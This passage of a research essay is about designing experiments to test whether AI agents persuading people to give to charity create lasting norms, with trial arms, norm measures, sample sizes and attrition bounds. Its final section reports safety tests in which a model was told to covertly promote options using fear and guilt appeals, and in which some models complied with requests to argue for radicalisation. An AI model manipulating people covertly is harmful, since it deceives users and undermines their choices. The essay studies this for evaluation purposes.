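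This explanation requires a large shift to other AI tools. If using an AI tool raises the probability of a test by 16 to 21 points, a difference of 1.6 points requires AI use before the autumn visits to have been 8 to 10 points higher among patients who had been offered the chatbot. Only 17 percent of them had used it, so about half of those users would have had to turn to another AI tool because of that experience. That is possible, as 84 percent of users who answered the survey rated the chatbot very helpful. But the comparison group could also have discovered other tools by then, which would have narrowed the difference.

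A lasting change in what patients ask for would be persistence in the strict sense, because nothing would have influenced them in the meantime. The immediate results make it plausible that patients' requests affect testing. Testing rose by about 9 points among doctors who considered patients' own medical knowledge very helpful, and by less than 1 point among the rest. Patients can also apply a simple rule like "ask for a test" to a new complaint, whereas a warning about a particular drug may be irrelevant the next time. But more than four in five conversations consisted of a single question and reply, and it would be surprising if such a short exchange changed what many people asked of a doctor several months later.

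Another possible explanation is that the extra tests led to more tests without anyone changing their mind, because a test in June can reveal something that doctors want to check again in November. The effect would then last in the way that efficient appliances keep saving electricity after the letters stop. Chen and colleagues expect that most later visits were for unrelated conditions, which would limit how much this could explain. The hospital's records include diagnoses, so the researchers could check whether the extra autumn tests were for the same complaints as in June. To separate the other two explanations, they would need to ask patients at the later visit whether they had consulted an AI tool beforehand and whether the test had been their own idea.

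## Comparisons and measures needed to show a lasting norm

The hospital study recorded what patients did months later but could not show why. A trial of AI agents and charitable giving would have the same problem unless the researchers decided in advance which explanations to separate. The trial would need to test the claim in the title of the donation study by Feng and colleagues, that groups of AI agents shape social norms, and also whether the norm lasts.

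### Four claims of increasing strength

| Claim | Comparison it requires |
|---|---|
| People give more during the session | Five agents against a neutral chat, at the end of the session |
| People give more later, when alone | The same two groups, weeks later, with no agents present |
| Giving has become a habit that survives withdrawal | People whose sessions have stopped against controls, over several months |
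| A real group shares a norm of giving | Whole groups with and without the agents, including members who never met them |

Evidence for one claim does not establish the ones above it in the table. Suppose the office near the café starts a monthly collection for Save the Children. The office could have a norm of giving even if Lena gives every month because everyone else does and ignores every appeal that reaches her at home.

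Researchers can test the first three claims online with strangers, but testing for a shared norm requires people who already know each other. Two trials are therefore more practical than one. The online trial would show which kind of conversation is worth testing in real groups.

### Five kinds of conversation

In the online trial, everyone has a 15-minute chat once a week for eight weeks. Software randomly assigns each person to one of five groups, called arms.

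| Arm | Weeks 1 to 7 | Week 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral chat | One agent, on an unrelated subject | The same |
| One agent | One agent arguing for giving | The same |
| Five agents once | One agent, on an unrelated subject | Five agents arguing for giving |
| Five agents weekly | Five agents arguing for giving | The same |
| Human group | Five people arguing for giving | The same |

The neutral chat arm provides the comparison that Feng and colleagues lacked. People in this arm get the same donation requests at the same times as everyone else. Comparing this arm with the single persuasive agent arm isolates the effect of the arguments.

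Comparing one agent with five isolates the effect of the number of agents only if the single agent presents everything the five would have said between them. Song and colleagues did this in their experiment on social issues. If five agents each week have no more effect than one, the group adds nothing beyond the arguments themselves, and there is little reason to talk about norms.

In the two arms with five agents, one group hears from the agents weekly and the other in a single session. Holding the single session in week 8 means that, at every follow-up, the same time has passed since each group's last session. If it were held in week 1, that group would have gone seven weeks without hearing from the agents by the end of the trial, while the weekly group would have just heard from them. Kirk's trials of warm chatbots had this problem.

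The human group shows whether it matters that the other members are people. Earlier evidence gives no clear prediction. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* cites an experiment in which children conformed to a group of robots while adults tended to resist.

This arm is also the hardest to run. Mutzner and colleagues needed three people online at once for each group, and when one left, the session ended for the others. Of the 310 people who began, 246 finished the group game. Hiring the five human members would avoid most of these losses, and if they really do give to the charity, nobody would have to lie about giving. The researchers would also need to match the human and AI messages in length and number, since the AI systems that beat champion debaters did so mostly by writing more.

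### Stopping half of the conversations

After week 8, software randomly assigns half of the people in each arm receiving weekly persuasion to stop their sessions and the other half to continue for another eight weeks. The difference between the two halves shows what the further sessions add. If participants could choose, the least persuaded would probably stop first, which would make stopping look more damaging than it is.

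Half of the neutral chats must stop as well. Someone who leaves the trial's weekly routine loses the persuasive arguments, but also a regular payment and some company. People whose neutral chats stop lose the same payment and company, so comparing them with people whose persuasive chats stop isolates the retained effect of the persuasion.

Researchers also need more than one request to detect a habit. The trial could pay everyone a small bonus in weeks 12, 20 and 32, with the same option to donate each time. This would help to show whether giving keeps falling or levels off. Researchers should count standing orders separately, because a monthly payment continues until the donor cancels it, whether or not the donor has formed a habit.

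### A request with no visible link to the chats

Participants may recognise the researchers in the later requests and remember what they seemed to want. The closest precedent for a disguised follow-up is the last game in the experiment by Mutzner and colleagues. They presented it as a new interaction, but participants played it straight after the group game.

The follow-up would be better disguised if it came weeks after the intervention and from a different sender. The company that recruits participants could invite them to an ordinary survey on another subject and let them give away part of their payment at the end. The team that sends the invitation should not know who was in which arm. Airoldi and Christakis (2024), in *Induction of social contagion for diverse outcomes in structured experiments*, used a similar separation in a health trial in Honduras, where one team delivered the programme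 and another collected the data.

Researchers can distinguish a general tendency to give from a better opinion of one organisation by making half of the requests for Save the Children and half for an unrelated charity. They should also ask about other donations, because a person who gives Save the Children $3 more might give the local food bank $3 less, and so be no more generous overall.

Participants can't consent to a request they don't know is coming, but they can agree at the start that later tasks may be part of the research and that the researchers will explain them at the end. After that explanation, participants should be able to withdraw their data and take back any money they gave. The share who take it back would also help show whether people gave under pressure, since those who did have more reason to want their money back.

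### The same AI for sixteen weeks

Feng and colleagues named the exact version of GPT-4 they used, which is enough for a single session. In a study that runs for months, the company hosting the model may replace it. A drop in giving in week 6 could then mean that people had tired of the agents or that the new model was less persuasive. Using a model with downloadable weights avoids this problem because researchers can keep their own copy, as Kirk's team could with Llama. Researchers also need to keep the instructions, the settings and the information the agents carry over from earlier weeks fixed. If a change is unavoidable, every arm of the study should get it on the same day.

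Participants will use other AI systems in the meantime, and some may ask them whether a charity is trustworthy. Random assignment balances this use at the start of the trial but not afterwards, because a month of persuasive chats could itself make people consult AI more often. Researchers should therefore record outside use in every arm, but not drop heavy users or adjust the main result for use that began after the chats did, because this could remove part of the effect or introduce a bias. Usage logs are better than memory, but only about half of the participants shared them in the trial that blocked AI tools.

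### Paying people to guess what others think

The questions about norms in Feng's study concerned the agents, so they could not show what participants expected of other people.

Krupka and Weber (2008) developed a better method in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*. People read about a choice someone else faces and rate how socially appropriate each option is, from "very socially inappropriate" to "very socially appropriate". They earn money if their rating matches the one most other respondents gave. A person who privately thinks keeping all the money is fine, but knows that others disapprove, does best by reporting the disapproval. The scale has four points and no neutral one, because people trying to match each other might all pick the middle.

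Krupka and Weber used the ratings to predict behaviour. They assumed that a person chooses the action *a* with the highest value of

u(a) = V(π(a)) + γ × N(a)

Here π(a) is the money the person keeps, V is how much they value it, N(a) is how appropriate others consider the action, and γ is how much the person cares about that.

Suppose Lena has $5, values money at face value and has a γ of 1. Her colleagues rate giving nothing at −0.2 and giving $1 at 0.4, on a scale from −1 to 1. Keeping everything is worth 5 − 0.2 = 4.8 to her and giving $1 is worth 4 + 0.4 = 4.4, so she keeps everything. If her colleagues' rating of giving nothing fell to −0.9, keeping everything would be worth only 4.1 and she would give $1. She would also give $1 if the ratings stayed the same but her γ rose to 2, because keeping everything would be worth 4.6 and giving $1 would be worth 4.8. The matching game can detect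 the change in her colleagues' ratings but not the change in how much she cares about them.

The method has held up well in tests. König-Kersting (2024), in *On the robustness of social norm elicitation*, cites evidence that the order of the questions does not affect the answers and that people with different roles in a game report the same norms. The method also works outside the laboratory. *MECHANISMS Study*, the protocol for a project on smoking and vaping among teenagers, adapted it for whole school year groups. Pupils earned money for matching the most common answer in their own year. *Moderators of peer influence effects for adolescents' smoking and vaping norms* explains that this reduces the temptation to give a respectable answer, because pupils report what they think others believe.

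In a trial with AI agents, however, matching could mislead researchers in a way it would not in a school. Participants who have all heard five agents praise giving for eight weeks could match each other by repeating what the agents said, even if none of them agreed with it. They should therefore earn money for matching people who had no contact with the agents. In an office, these would be the untreated colleagues, whose approval matters more to Lena than a chatbot's.

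Guesses about what others do are easier to reward, because researchers can check them against actual gifts. Szekely and colleagues paid for both kinds of guess in their 30-day experiment, checking guesses about approval against what the other members had privately said one should contribute. They also asked for a whole distribution instead of an average. If Lena expects an average gift of $2.50, she may think that everyone gives $2.50, which would be a clear norm, or that half the office gives $5 and the rest nothing, which would not.

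Their measure of a norm's strength multiplies agreement, accuracy and specificity, but doesn't depend on what the norm requires. An office where everyone correctly expects everyone else to give nothing would get a high score. Researchers would therefore have to report the expected amount as well as the strength.

Private opinions are harder to measure than guesses about others. *A structured approach to a diagnostic of collective practices* discusses surveys about the age at which girls marry. Some people may say what they think the government or a charity wants to hear, and others what they think their neighbours approve of. If people only repeat what they think their neighbours believe, researchers cannot discover that most of them privately disagree with the custom. Eight weeks of chats with agents that favour giving would create the same pressure to agree, so the team asking for private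 opinions should have no visible connection with the chats.

### Giving that depends on other people's gifts

Bicchieri's definition requires a conditional preference, which a single donation cannot reveal. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, showed how to measure this preference directly. In Zurich, 44 students in groups of four, with 20 tokens each, played a public goods game like the one Mutzner and colleagues used.

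Every student first chose a contribution in the usual way. They then filled in a 21-row table, stating what they would contribute for each average amount, from 0 to 20, that the other three might contribute. A die roll then selected one member of each group, whose contribution came from the row of their table that matched the others' average. Because any row could count, students had a reason to answer all of them seriously.

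Half of the students contributed more when others did. About 30 percent contributed nothing, however much the others contributed. Another 14 percent matched the others up to about half of the tokens, then contributed less as the others contributed more.

A donation trial could use the same table with gifts to charity. Omar, who acts from conviction, might enter $2.50 in every row, while Lena might match the others' average gift. In an office where that average is $2.50, both would give the same amount, and only their tables would differ. If eight weeks of chats raised people's gifts by the same amount in every row, the agents would have changed how much people want to give regardless of what others do. If gifts instead rose more steeply from row to row than before, people would have come to depend more on what others do.

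A steeper donation table doesn't prove that there is a social norm, because people may take others' gifts as a sign that the charity is good, so researchers also need to vary whether others approve. In the Spanish experiment, which did this, others' approval mattered more than their behaviour. Bicchieri and Xiao (2007), in *Do the right thing*, found the opposite when they changed people's beliefs about how others had divided money with a stranger. When what others did conflicted with what they thought right, only their behaviour predicted how much people gave. The two games differ in many ways, and neither result is a safe guide to charitable giving, so the donation table should include both approval and behaviour.

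### Willingness to sanction

Ruth, who gives out of habit, might fill in her table just as Omar does, but he might mind if a colleague gave nothing, and she would not. Fehr and Fischbacher (2004), in *Third-party punishment and social norms*, measured this kind of disapproval by letting people who had lost nothing pay to punish others. Almost two-thirds of these observers punished someone who had shared money unequally, and they punished larger violations more. People who had been harmed themselves punished much more strongly, but an injured person may simply want revenge, which is a reason to use observers.

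The timing of punishment also matters, because the threat of it can influence contributions. Szekely and colleagues therefore left punishment to the last day. They also asked participants how much punishment they expected. On average, participants expected people who had contributed too little to lose 7.0 points, and people who had contributed their fair share to lose 3.4. Such expectations show whether people believe breaking a norm has consequences, even if nobody enforces it.

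Punishing people for keeping their own money is harder to justify than punishing someone who lets down a group. A milder version would let observers pay to send a message of approval or disapproval. In the smoking project, pupils could instead donate money to an anti-smoking programme, and *Mediation analysis investigating the mechanisms of two school-based smoking prevention interventions* treats those donations as willingness to pay to support the norm. Donations would not work here because they would not distinguish support for a norm of giving from giving itself.

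Jiménez-Buedo (2026), in *Measurement in the Ultimatum and Dictator Games*, doubts that games about dividing money measure anything in the way a thermometer measures temperature. Researchers use the same game to study generosity, fairness and sensitivity to norms, often without defining any of them, and small changes in the set-up change the results. She considers the games useful for testing hypotheses in a particular setting, which is how a randomised comparison uses them, since every arm plays the same game. But her criticism is a good reason not to infer a norm from one game alone, or to treat a score from one office as comparable with one from another country.

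### Randomising whole offices

If the agents create a norm in a real group, members who never talked with the agents should change too. Randomly assigning individuals, the usual method, would then be misleading. Suppose half of the people in Lena's office talk with the agents and give an average of $1.00 a month, while the others follow their colleagues' example and give $0.80. In similar offices without any agents, the average is $0.40. Someone who compared people within the office would find an effect of $0.20 and miss the $0.40 increase that both halves share.

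*Maternal and child health intervention to promote behaviour change*, a report on the same health trial that Airoldi and Christakis analysed, separates three effects. If Y(1, p) is the average gift of treated people in a group where a share p is treated, and Y(0, p) is that of their untreated colleagues, they are:

- direct effect = Y(1, p) − Y(0, p) = 1.00 − 0.80 = $0.20
- spillover effect = Y(0, p) − Y(0, 0) = 0.80 − 0.40 = $0.40
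- total effect on the treated = Y(1, p) − Y(0, 0) = 1.00 − 0.40 = $0.60

Baird, Bohren and colleagues (2017) explain in *Optimal Design of Experiments in the Presence of Interference* that measuring all three takes two rounds of random assignment. The first sets the share of each group's members to treat, which is zero for some groups. The second selects those members. In the giving trial, offices could have 0, 25, 50 or 100 percent of their staff in weekly chats with five agents and everyone else in neutral chats. If untreated people's gifts barely rose at 25 percent but rose steeply at 50, that would suggest a threshold like the one in Centola's naming game.

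Varying the share of people treated in each group helps measure spillovers, but Baird and colleagues show that the more a design reveals about spillovers, the less precisely it estimates the simple difference between treated people and people in untreated groups. Their method also assumes that people influence only others in their own group, so two offices that share a canteen should count as one group.

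Researchers need to know what share of the whole group was actually treated, as well as the share they planned to treat. Baird and colleagues mention a study that sampled every fourth household in a neighbourhood and offered the treatment to 80 percent of those, so only 20 percent of the neighbourhood was treated. Similarly, if half of an office joins the trial and half of those who join talk with the agents, three quarters of the staff have no contact with them.

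Airoldi and Christakis used this kind of design on a large scale. They assigned each of 176 villages a share of households, from 0 to 100 percent, for health workers to visit every month for 22 months. They then surveyed residents of both visited and unvisited households. Of 117 measures of knowledge, attitudes and practices, 33 showed a significant direct effect and 18 a significant spillover. The effects reached friends of friends, but knowledge spread more easily than behaviour. The final survey came shortly after the visits ended, so it cannot show how long the changes lasted.

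Researchers testing whether a norm has spread need to measure people's beliefs about others as well as their behaviour. Untreated colleagues might give more because someone told them how the charity spends its money. To show that a norm had spread, researchers would also have to show that these colleagues expect others to give and believe that others approve of giving.

The most demanding test is whether newcomers adopt the norm. People who join an office after the AI agents have gone can learn about giving only from their colleagues. If they give more than newcomers to untreated offices, and expect others to do the same, the group is passing on the norm without the AI. Student halls would suit this test because many new members arrive every year.

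Researchers must also withdraw the agents from whole groups. If half of an office kept talking with the agents, those people could sustain the norm for everyone else, and withdrawing the agents from the other half would appear to have no effect.

### What sustained pressure costs

Some people in Feng's study felt pressured after half an hour. Eight weeks could create more pressure, especially if participants think their pay depends on pleasing the agents. Participants should know, before they agree to take part, that the agents are AI systems and will argue for giving. They should also be able to skip sessions without losing money. Song and colleagues found that younger participants were more susceptible to groups of agents. This finding and the evidence on children and robots are reasons to start with adults.

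Higher donations don't show that a programme has done good overall. When fundraisers near Chicago let households decline a visit by ticking a box, giving fell by more than a quarter, apparently because many people wanted to avoid being asked. The trial could measure this by letting participants choose between another session with the agents and a neutral chat that pays slightly less. If people would give up an average of $0.30 to avoid a session that raises $0.50 for charity, the loss to participants offsets more than half of the gain, even before counting the money they donate.

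The trial would cost far more than it raised. Feng and colleagues paid each person $5 for one session, which raised gifts by $0.81 at best. At $5 each, eight sessions would cost $40 a person. That is acceptable for research, but a charity would not pay people to attend, and few may come back every week to talk about donating unpaid. Researchers could pay one more group only for the surveys, to show how many people would keep talking with the agents voluntarily.

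In real groups, untreated employees may face disapproval from colleagues because of a trial they never joined, and those on low pay may find it hardest to refuse to give. Payment can't solve this problem. Researchers could limit the harm by keeping individual gifts private, but people would then see less of what others do, and a norm would be less likely to form. Researchers could also stop the trial in any office where staff report being pressed to give. But stopping the chats may not end the pressure, because staff who have really acquired a norm will keep enforcing it after the researchers have left. Their colleagues can't get away from it as easily as an online participant, who can close the window.

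## Sample size, dropout and prediction from short-run results

Even with the right comparisons, a trial can have too few people to detect what remains of an effect months later. Researchers can calculate in advance how many people they need.

### How many people a follow-up needs

For the usual power of 80 percent, researchers who compare two groups of equal size need this many people in each:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

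Here d is the difference between the groups' averages, measured in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from the usual significance threshold of 0.05 and the 0.84 from the 80 percent power.

Because d is squared, an effect half as large takes four times as many people to detect. The next table assumes an immediate effect of 0.40, close to the one in Sheen's experiment on kidney sales. Retention of 40 percent is similar to the one-month results on political opinions, and retention of 14 percent is similar to the ten-month results.

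| Share of the effect that remains | Effect to detect | People per group at follow-up | People to recruit per group if 30% don't return | Offices of 20 per group, if everyone returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.40 | 98 | 140 | 10 |
| 40% | 0.16 | 613 | 876 | 60 |
| 14% | 0.056 | about 5,000 | about 7,150 | about 490 |

A team might recruit 98 people per group because that is enough to detect the effect on the day of the intervention. If 40 percent of the effect remained at follow-up, the team would have only a 20 percent chance of detecting it, even if every participant came back.

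The last column applies when researchers assign whole offices. Colleagues resemble each other, so 20 people from one office provide less information than 20 strangers. The sample must grow by a factor of

D = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of people in each office and ρ, the intraclass correlation, is the share of the variation in giving that lies between offices. With 20 people per office and a ρ of 0.05, D is 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95. Larger offices are not much help. With 100 people in each, D rises to 5.95, so the 60 offices in the middle row would fall only to 37, while the number of people would triple.

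For groups of unequal size, the smallest effect that a study can reliably detect is

d = 2.8 × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

The donation study by Feng and colleagues compared groups of 13 and 16 people. With groups that small, the true difference would have to be about 1.05 standard deviations, which is very large, for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The published donations suggest a difference of roughly 0.6 standard deviations. If that were the true effect, the study had about a one in three chance of detecting it.

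Much larger studies can also be too small at follow-up. In the donation experiment in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, the published confidence interval implies that the researchers could reliably detect a difference of about 7 pence between the AI and control groups. That was enough to detect the immediate effect of 21 pence. But if the effect had shrunk to a seventh of that months later, or about 3 pence, they would probably have missed it even if every participant had returned.

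The online trial of AI agents and giving has five arms, and half of the people in four of them stop their sessions, which leaves nine groups to compare. With 876 people in each group, the trial would need about 7,900 participants. Sessions at $5 each would cost up to $455,000, compared with the $170 that Feng and colleagues paid.

Researchers can reduce the number of participants they need by measuring the outcome before the intervention and adjusting for it. If that measurement has a correlation of r with the one at follow-up, the required sample size is multiplied by 1 − r², so a correlation of 0.7 roughly halves it. But the correlation usually weakens over time, so the adjustment helps least at the latest follow-up.

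### When more treated people drop out

Recruiting extra people makes up for dropout only if the same kinds of people leave each group. Suppose researchers assign 1,000 people to chats that encourage donating and 1,000 to neutral chats. Months later, 800 people from the neutral group return, and 160 of them (20 percent) donate. Only 600 return from the persuasive group, but 180 of them (30 percent) donate. The persuasive chats may have raised giving by 10 percentage points, or they may have driven away people who dislike being asked for money.

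*Training, Wages, and Sample Selection* (Lee, 2008) shows how to calculate the range of effects that such data allow. In this example, the method assumes that the persuasive chats made some people leave but made nobody stay who would otherwise have left. The 600 treated people who returned would then also have returned as controls. Because assignment was random, about 600 of the 800 returning controls would also have returned after the persuasive chats, and the other 200 would have left.

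Nobody can tell which controls those 200 are, but there are limits to how many of them donated.

| Donors among the 200 extra controls | Donors among the other 600 | Giving rate of those 600 | Effect of the chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 160 | 26.7% | 3.3 points |
| 40 | 120 | 20% | 10 points |
| 160 | 0 | 0% | 30 points |

The apparent gain of 10 points therefore becomes a range of 3.3 to 30 points. *Correcting Attrition Bias using Changes-in-Changes* (2022) describes this version of the method for yes-or-no outcomes. When the outcome is an amount, researchers instead remove the highest or lowest values from the group that kept more of its participants.

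The range describes only people who would return under either assignment, here about 60 percent of the total, and it leaves out sampling error. Its lower end is equivalent to 180 donors in one group of 1,000 and 160 in another, and chance would produce a gap that large almost a quarter of the time if the chats had no effect. So this trial could not rule out that they had none.

The width of the range depends more on how much the loss differs between the groups than on how large it is overall. If 780 treated people had returned and 30 percent of them had donated, the range would be only 9.5 to 12.1 points. Lee used the method to study whether an American job training programme raised wages, which researchers can observe only for people who have jobs. About 90 weeks after assignment, wages were missing for 54 percent of people, yet the estimated range for the effect was 4.2 to 4.3 percent,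 because almost the same share of each group was employed.

However, the assumption that treatment pushes everyone in the same direction may be wrong. Some people might leave because five agents irritate them, while others stay because they enjoy the company. *Robustify and Tighten the Lee Bounds* (2023) notes that this assumption may be too strong even among people with similar characteristics. Without it, anywhere from none to all of the missing people in each group could have donated, so the effect on everyone assigned could be anywhere from −18 to 42 points.

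Return rates alone can't show whether the assumption holds. Even if 700 people came back in each group, the chats might have driven away 100 reluctant donors and kept 100 enthusiastic ones who would otherwise have left. As a partial check, Lee suggests comparing what the returning people in each group were like before the trial. A difference would be a warning, but similar groups could still differ in ways that nobody measured.

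### Why "no significant decay" is weak evidence

Suppose a trial has 98 people per group, everyone returns for the follow-up, and the effect falls from 0.40 standard deviations to 0.20. If people's first and later answers have a correlation of 0.5, the 95 percent confidence interval for the change runs from a loss of 0.48 to a gain of 0.08. The researchers could truthfully report "no significant decay" although half of the effect seems to have gone. A smaller trial would be even more likely to find no significant decay.

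An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on those who claim that the effect lasted. Before collecting data, the researchers choose the largest loss they would consider unimportant, such as 0.10, a quarter of the expected effect. The test assumes that the loss was at least that large, and the researchers can claim persistence only if the data rule this out. To do so, the whole 90 percent interval for the change must lie above −0.10. (A full equivalence test also rules out a gain of more than 0.10, which matters less here.) In the example, the interval reaches −0.43, so the researchers cannot claim that the effect lasted.

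Even if none of the effect had faded, the trial would need about 1,240 people per group to have an 80 percent chance of passing. The humility experiment that reported a retention ratio of 1.02 would also fail with this margin, because its interval included a loss of almost half.

Retention needs its own interval because it divides one uncertain number by another. One way to calculate it, Fieller's method, tries every possible ratio R and keeps those for which the data are compatible with

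E(t) − R × E(0) = 0

Suppose the effect is 0.40 at first and 0.16 later, so that retention is 40 percent. With the same correlation of 0.5, the intervals are:

| People per group | 95% interval for retention |
|---|---|
| 98 | −56% to 116% |
| 613 | 14% to 65% |
| 5,000 | 31% to 48% |

A study with 98 people per group cannot rule out that the effect reversed or grew. Even 613 people are only enough to show that some of the effect remained, not whether it was most of it or a small part.

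The choice of which studies to follow up can also distort estimates of retention. If a laboratory contacts people again only after the experiments with the largest immediate effects, some of those effects will have been large partly by luck. The effects measured later will tend to be smaller even if nobody returns to their earlier opinion.

A single follow-up also cannot show whether an effect levels off. Two of the possible courses described earlier for political opinions would leave 16 and 31 percent of the immediate effect after three months. If the immediate effect were 0.40, the remaining effects would be 0.06 and 0.12, and distinguishing them reliably would take about 4,400 people per group. Follow-ups after a few days and a few weeks need fewer people, because the effect is still large, and they show how fast it falls at first. Showing whether it levels off requires another follow-up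 after at least six months.

Each follow-up survey may remind people of the conversation, which could itself prolong the effect. Researchers can check this by not surveying a random part of the sample until the last follow-up. They should also decide in advance which follow-up date is the main test, because with four independent tests at the 5 percent level, at least one would be significant by chance about 19 percent of the time.

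### Predicting the later effect from an early one

A surrogate outcome is an early measurement used to predict a later one. If it predicted well enough, researchers could skip the wait. Susan Athey and colleagues developed a widely used version called the surrogate index. It uses past data to work out the average later outcome, μ(S), of people with each early result S. In a new experiment, the prediction is

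later effect = average μ(S) of treated people − average μ(S) of controls

Suppose that in past surveys, people whose rating of their willingness to give was one point higher gave $0.50 more six months later. If a chat with AI agents raises the average rating by one point, the index predicts that people will give an average of $0.50 more six months later.

*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists three conditions for predicting a long-term effect from an early result. First, random assignment, or a good substitute, must make the groups in the new experiment comparable. Second, the early result must capture everything about the treatment that affects the later result, a condition called surrogacy, which Prentice proposed in 1989. Third, the relationship between early and later results must be the same in the past data as in the new experiment, a condition statisticians call comparability.

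Surrogacy is doubtful for the donation chat. Lena and a colleague in the control group might both rate their willingness to donate at 6 out of 7, Lena because five agents had just pressed her and her colleague because he cares about the charity. Six months later, he might give and she might not. Knowing who had the chat would then improve a prediction based on the ratings, but surrogacy assumes that it would not.

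Past data can also mislead. Generous people rate their willingness higher and give more later, so part of the $0.50 reflects their generosity. Raising someone's rating does not make them a generous person. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that such hidden differences lead researchers to overestimate later effects. In the worst case, a treatment improves the early measure but harms the later outcome, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox.

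A surrogate index also misses part of the effect when the treatment continues. *Inferring the Long-Term Causal Effects of Long-Term Treatments from Short-Term Experiments* (2023) shows that the prediction covers only the effects of treatment received before the early measurement. If people talk with a chatbot for a month, a prediction from first-day results leaves out the effects of the later conversations. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, participants' attachment to the AI grew over a month of conversations.

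### What online companies have learned

Online companies face this problem thousands of times a year, when they test a change for a week or two and want to know whether it will bring people back in six months. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collects the experience of 26 specialists from 15 online platforms and four universities.

The specialists largely agreed that effects seldom change direction. In 200 experiments at Netflix, a decision made after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95 percent of the time. The size of an effect is much less stable. Notification badges at Pinterest raised daily users by 7 percent at first but by only 2.5 percent later. At the music service Pandora, the effects of changing the amount of advertising could more than double between two months and a year.

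Short-run effects sometimes reverse, especially when a change affects quality. For a random group of users, Facebook stopped filtering out low-quality posts such as clickbait. After a month these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active. When Facebook sent fewer, more relevant notifications, people spent less time on the site at first but more after a year.

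Elaborate indices often predict a later outcome, such as visits in six months, no better than an early measurement of the same outcome, such as visits in the first week. The specialists also found that a surrogate works only for experiments of the same kind. One that works for experiments with notifications could be very misleading for a change in how a site ranks posts.

Companies can learn the link between early and late effects from their own past experiments, which avoids some of the problems with observational data, but chance can create a false link. If the treated group happens to contain unusually active people, its early and late results will both look good. Across many experiments, early and late effects will then appear correlated even if no treatment had any effect. The same shared error inflated the individual-level estimate of persistence in the study of US voters. The remedy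 Sigerson and colleagues describe is to split each experiment's participants at random and take the early effect from one half and the late effect from the other.

They conclude that nothing can replace a well-run long experiment, and that researchers need at least a few to check any surrogate. Their evidence mostly concerns permanent changes to a website, so the 95 percent agreement at Netflix is a better guide to a chatbot that people use every day than to a single conversation, after which the influence stops.

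### Rankings that survive and sizes that do not

Early results on AI persuasion can be a better guide to which of two persuaders will have the larger lasting effect than to how large that effect will be. After ten months, the AI systems' effect was still larger than the human persuaders', although both had mostly disappeared. The immediate effects were 12.9 points for the AI and 7.3 for the humans, so the order would have reversed only if the share of the effect that remained had been nearly 1.8 times as large for the humans as for the AI.

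When two persuaders' initial effects are closer together, a small difference in retention can reverse their order. If one moves opinions by 10 points and keeps 14 percent of the effect, 1.4 points remain, while one that moves them by 8 points and keeps 20 percent retains 1.6. Predicting the later order therefore requires either a large initial lead or evidence that both effects fade at similar rates. Similar rates are more plausible for two language models making factual arguments than for a factual argument and an emotional story.

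The size of an effect matters when someone has to weigh it against the cost. If a charity pays £1 per conversation for either an AI or a canvasser, and the AI raises 15 pence more each time, the AI is the better choice, but neither may be worth paying for unless people keep giving.

A researcher could estimate how much of a new effect will last by multiplying the immediate effect by the share that lasted in an earlier study. For an argument about British policy, 14 percent after ten months is a reasonable first guess. It would be a poor guess for conspiracy theories, where most of the effect seems to have lasted two months, or for donations, where the share that lasts is unknown.

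### Testing for manipulation before release

Companies that develop AI models release new ones every few months, so they can't wait a year to learn how each affects people. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI risks for governments, calls the general problem an "evidence dilemma". Acting early can lock in measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive evidence can leave people exposed to harm.

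In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) added a capability threshold for harmful manipulation. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches this threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations and severe harm could reasonably result. The company assesses each new frontier model before its first external release and sets a lower, early-warning threshold. It calls the manipulation threshold exploratory.

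Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) found that Gemini 3 Pro influenced people more than material made without AI did, but with "no significant uplift versus prior models". The model did not reach the alert threshold, and Google judged it acceptable to release.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports the tests behind that decision. In nine studies, 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. A third read cards that favoured one side. The others talked with Gemini 3 Pro for at least five exchanges. The researchers told the model to promote one option covertly and, in half of the conversations, to use manipulative techniques such as appeals to fear or guilt.

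Participants then rated their beliefs again and chose whether to take actions such as signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus. The AI had the most influence on investments and the least on supplements. In the supplement task, the AI without instructions to manipulate was less likely than the cards to strengthen people's existing preference. Results in India differed from those in the other two countries on most measures.

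How often the model used manipulative techniques did not predict its effect on people, so this measure could not serve as the surrogate the researchers had hoped for. In conversations about policy, the model used such techniques in 30.3 percent of its replies when told to and in 8.8 percent otherwise, yet the two versions influenced people about equally. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in belief.

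That result also shows a limit of tests without human participants. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) tested whether models would agree to argue for things such as radicalisation. Recent GPT and Claude models almost always refused, but Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every request. This does not contradict Google's finding, because a model can be willing to persuade without being unusually good at it. Researchers can run such tests quickly before a release, and a refusal prevents any harm, however large or small the effect on people would have been.

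A finding of "no significant uplift" has the same weakness as one of "no significant decay", since it depends on how large an increase the test could have detected. The nine studies averaged about 370 people per condition. With groups of that size, a comparison of two models could easily miss a difference of less than 10 percentage points in the share of people who act. An equivalence test with a margin set in advance would show whether a new model was at most slightly more manipulative than the last one.

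Measuring whether manipulation lasts also raises an ethical problem. The funds and supplements were invented, and participants had to watch an explanation and pass a quiz about it before they left. A follow-up months later would have measured the effect of the explanation as much as that of the manipulation, but postponing the explanation would have left people misled. Follow-up studies of accurate arguments about real policies avoid this problem, although the effects of accurate arguments may fade at a different rate from those of manipulation.

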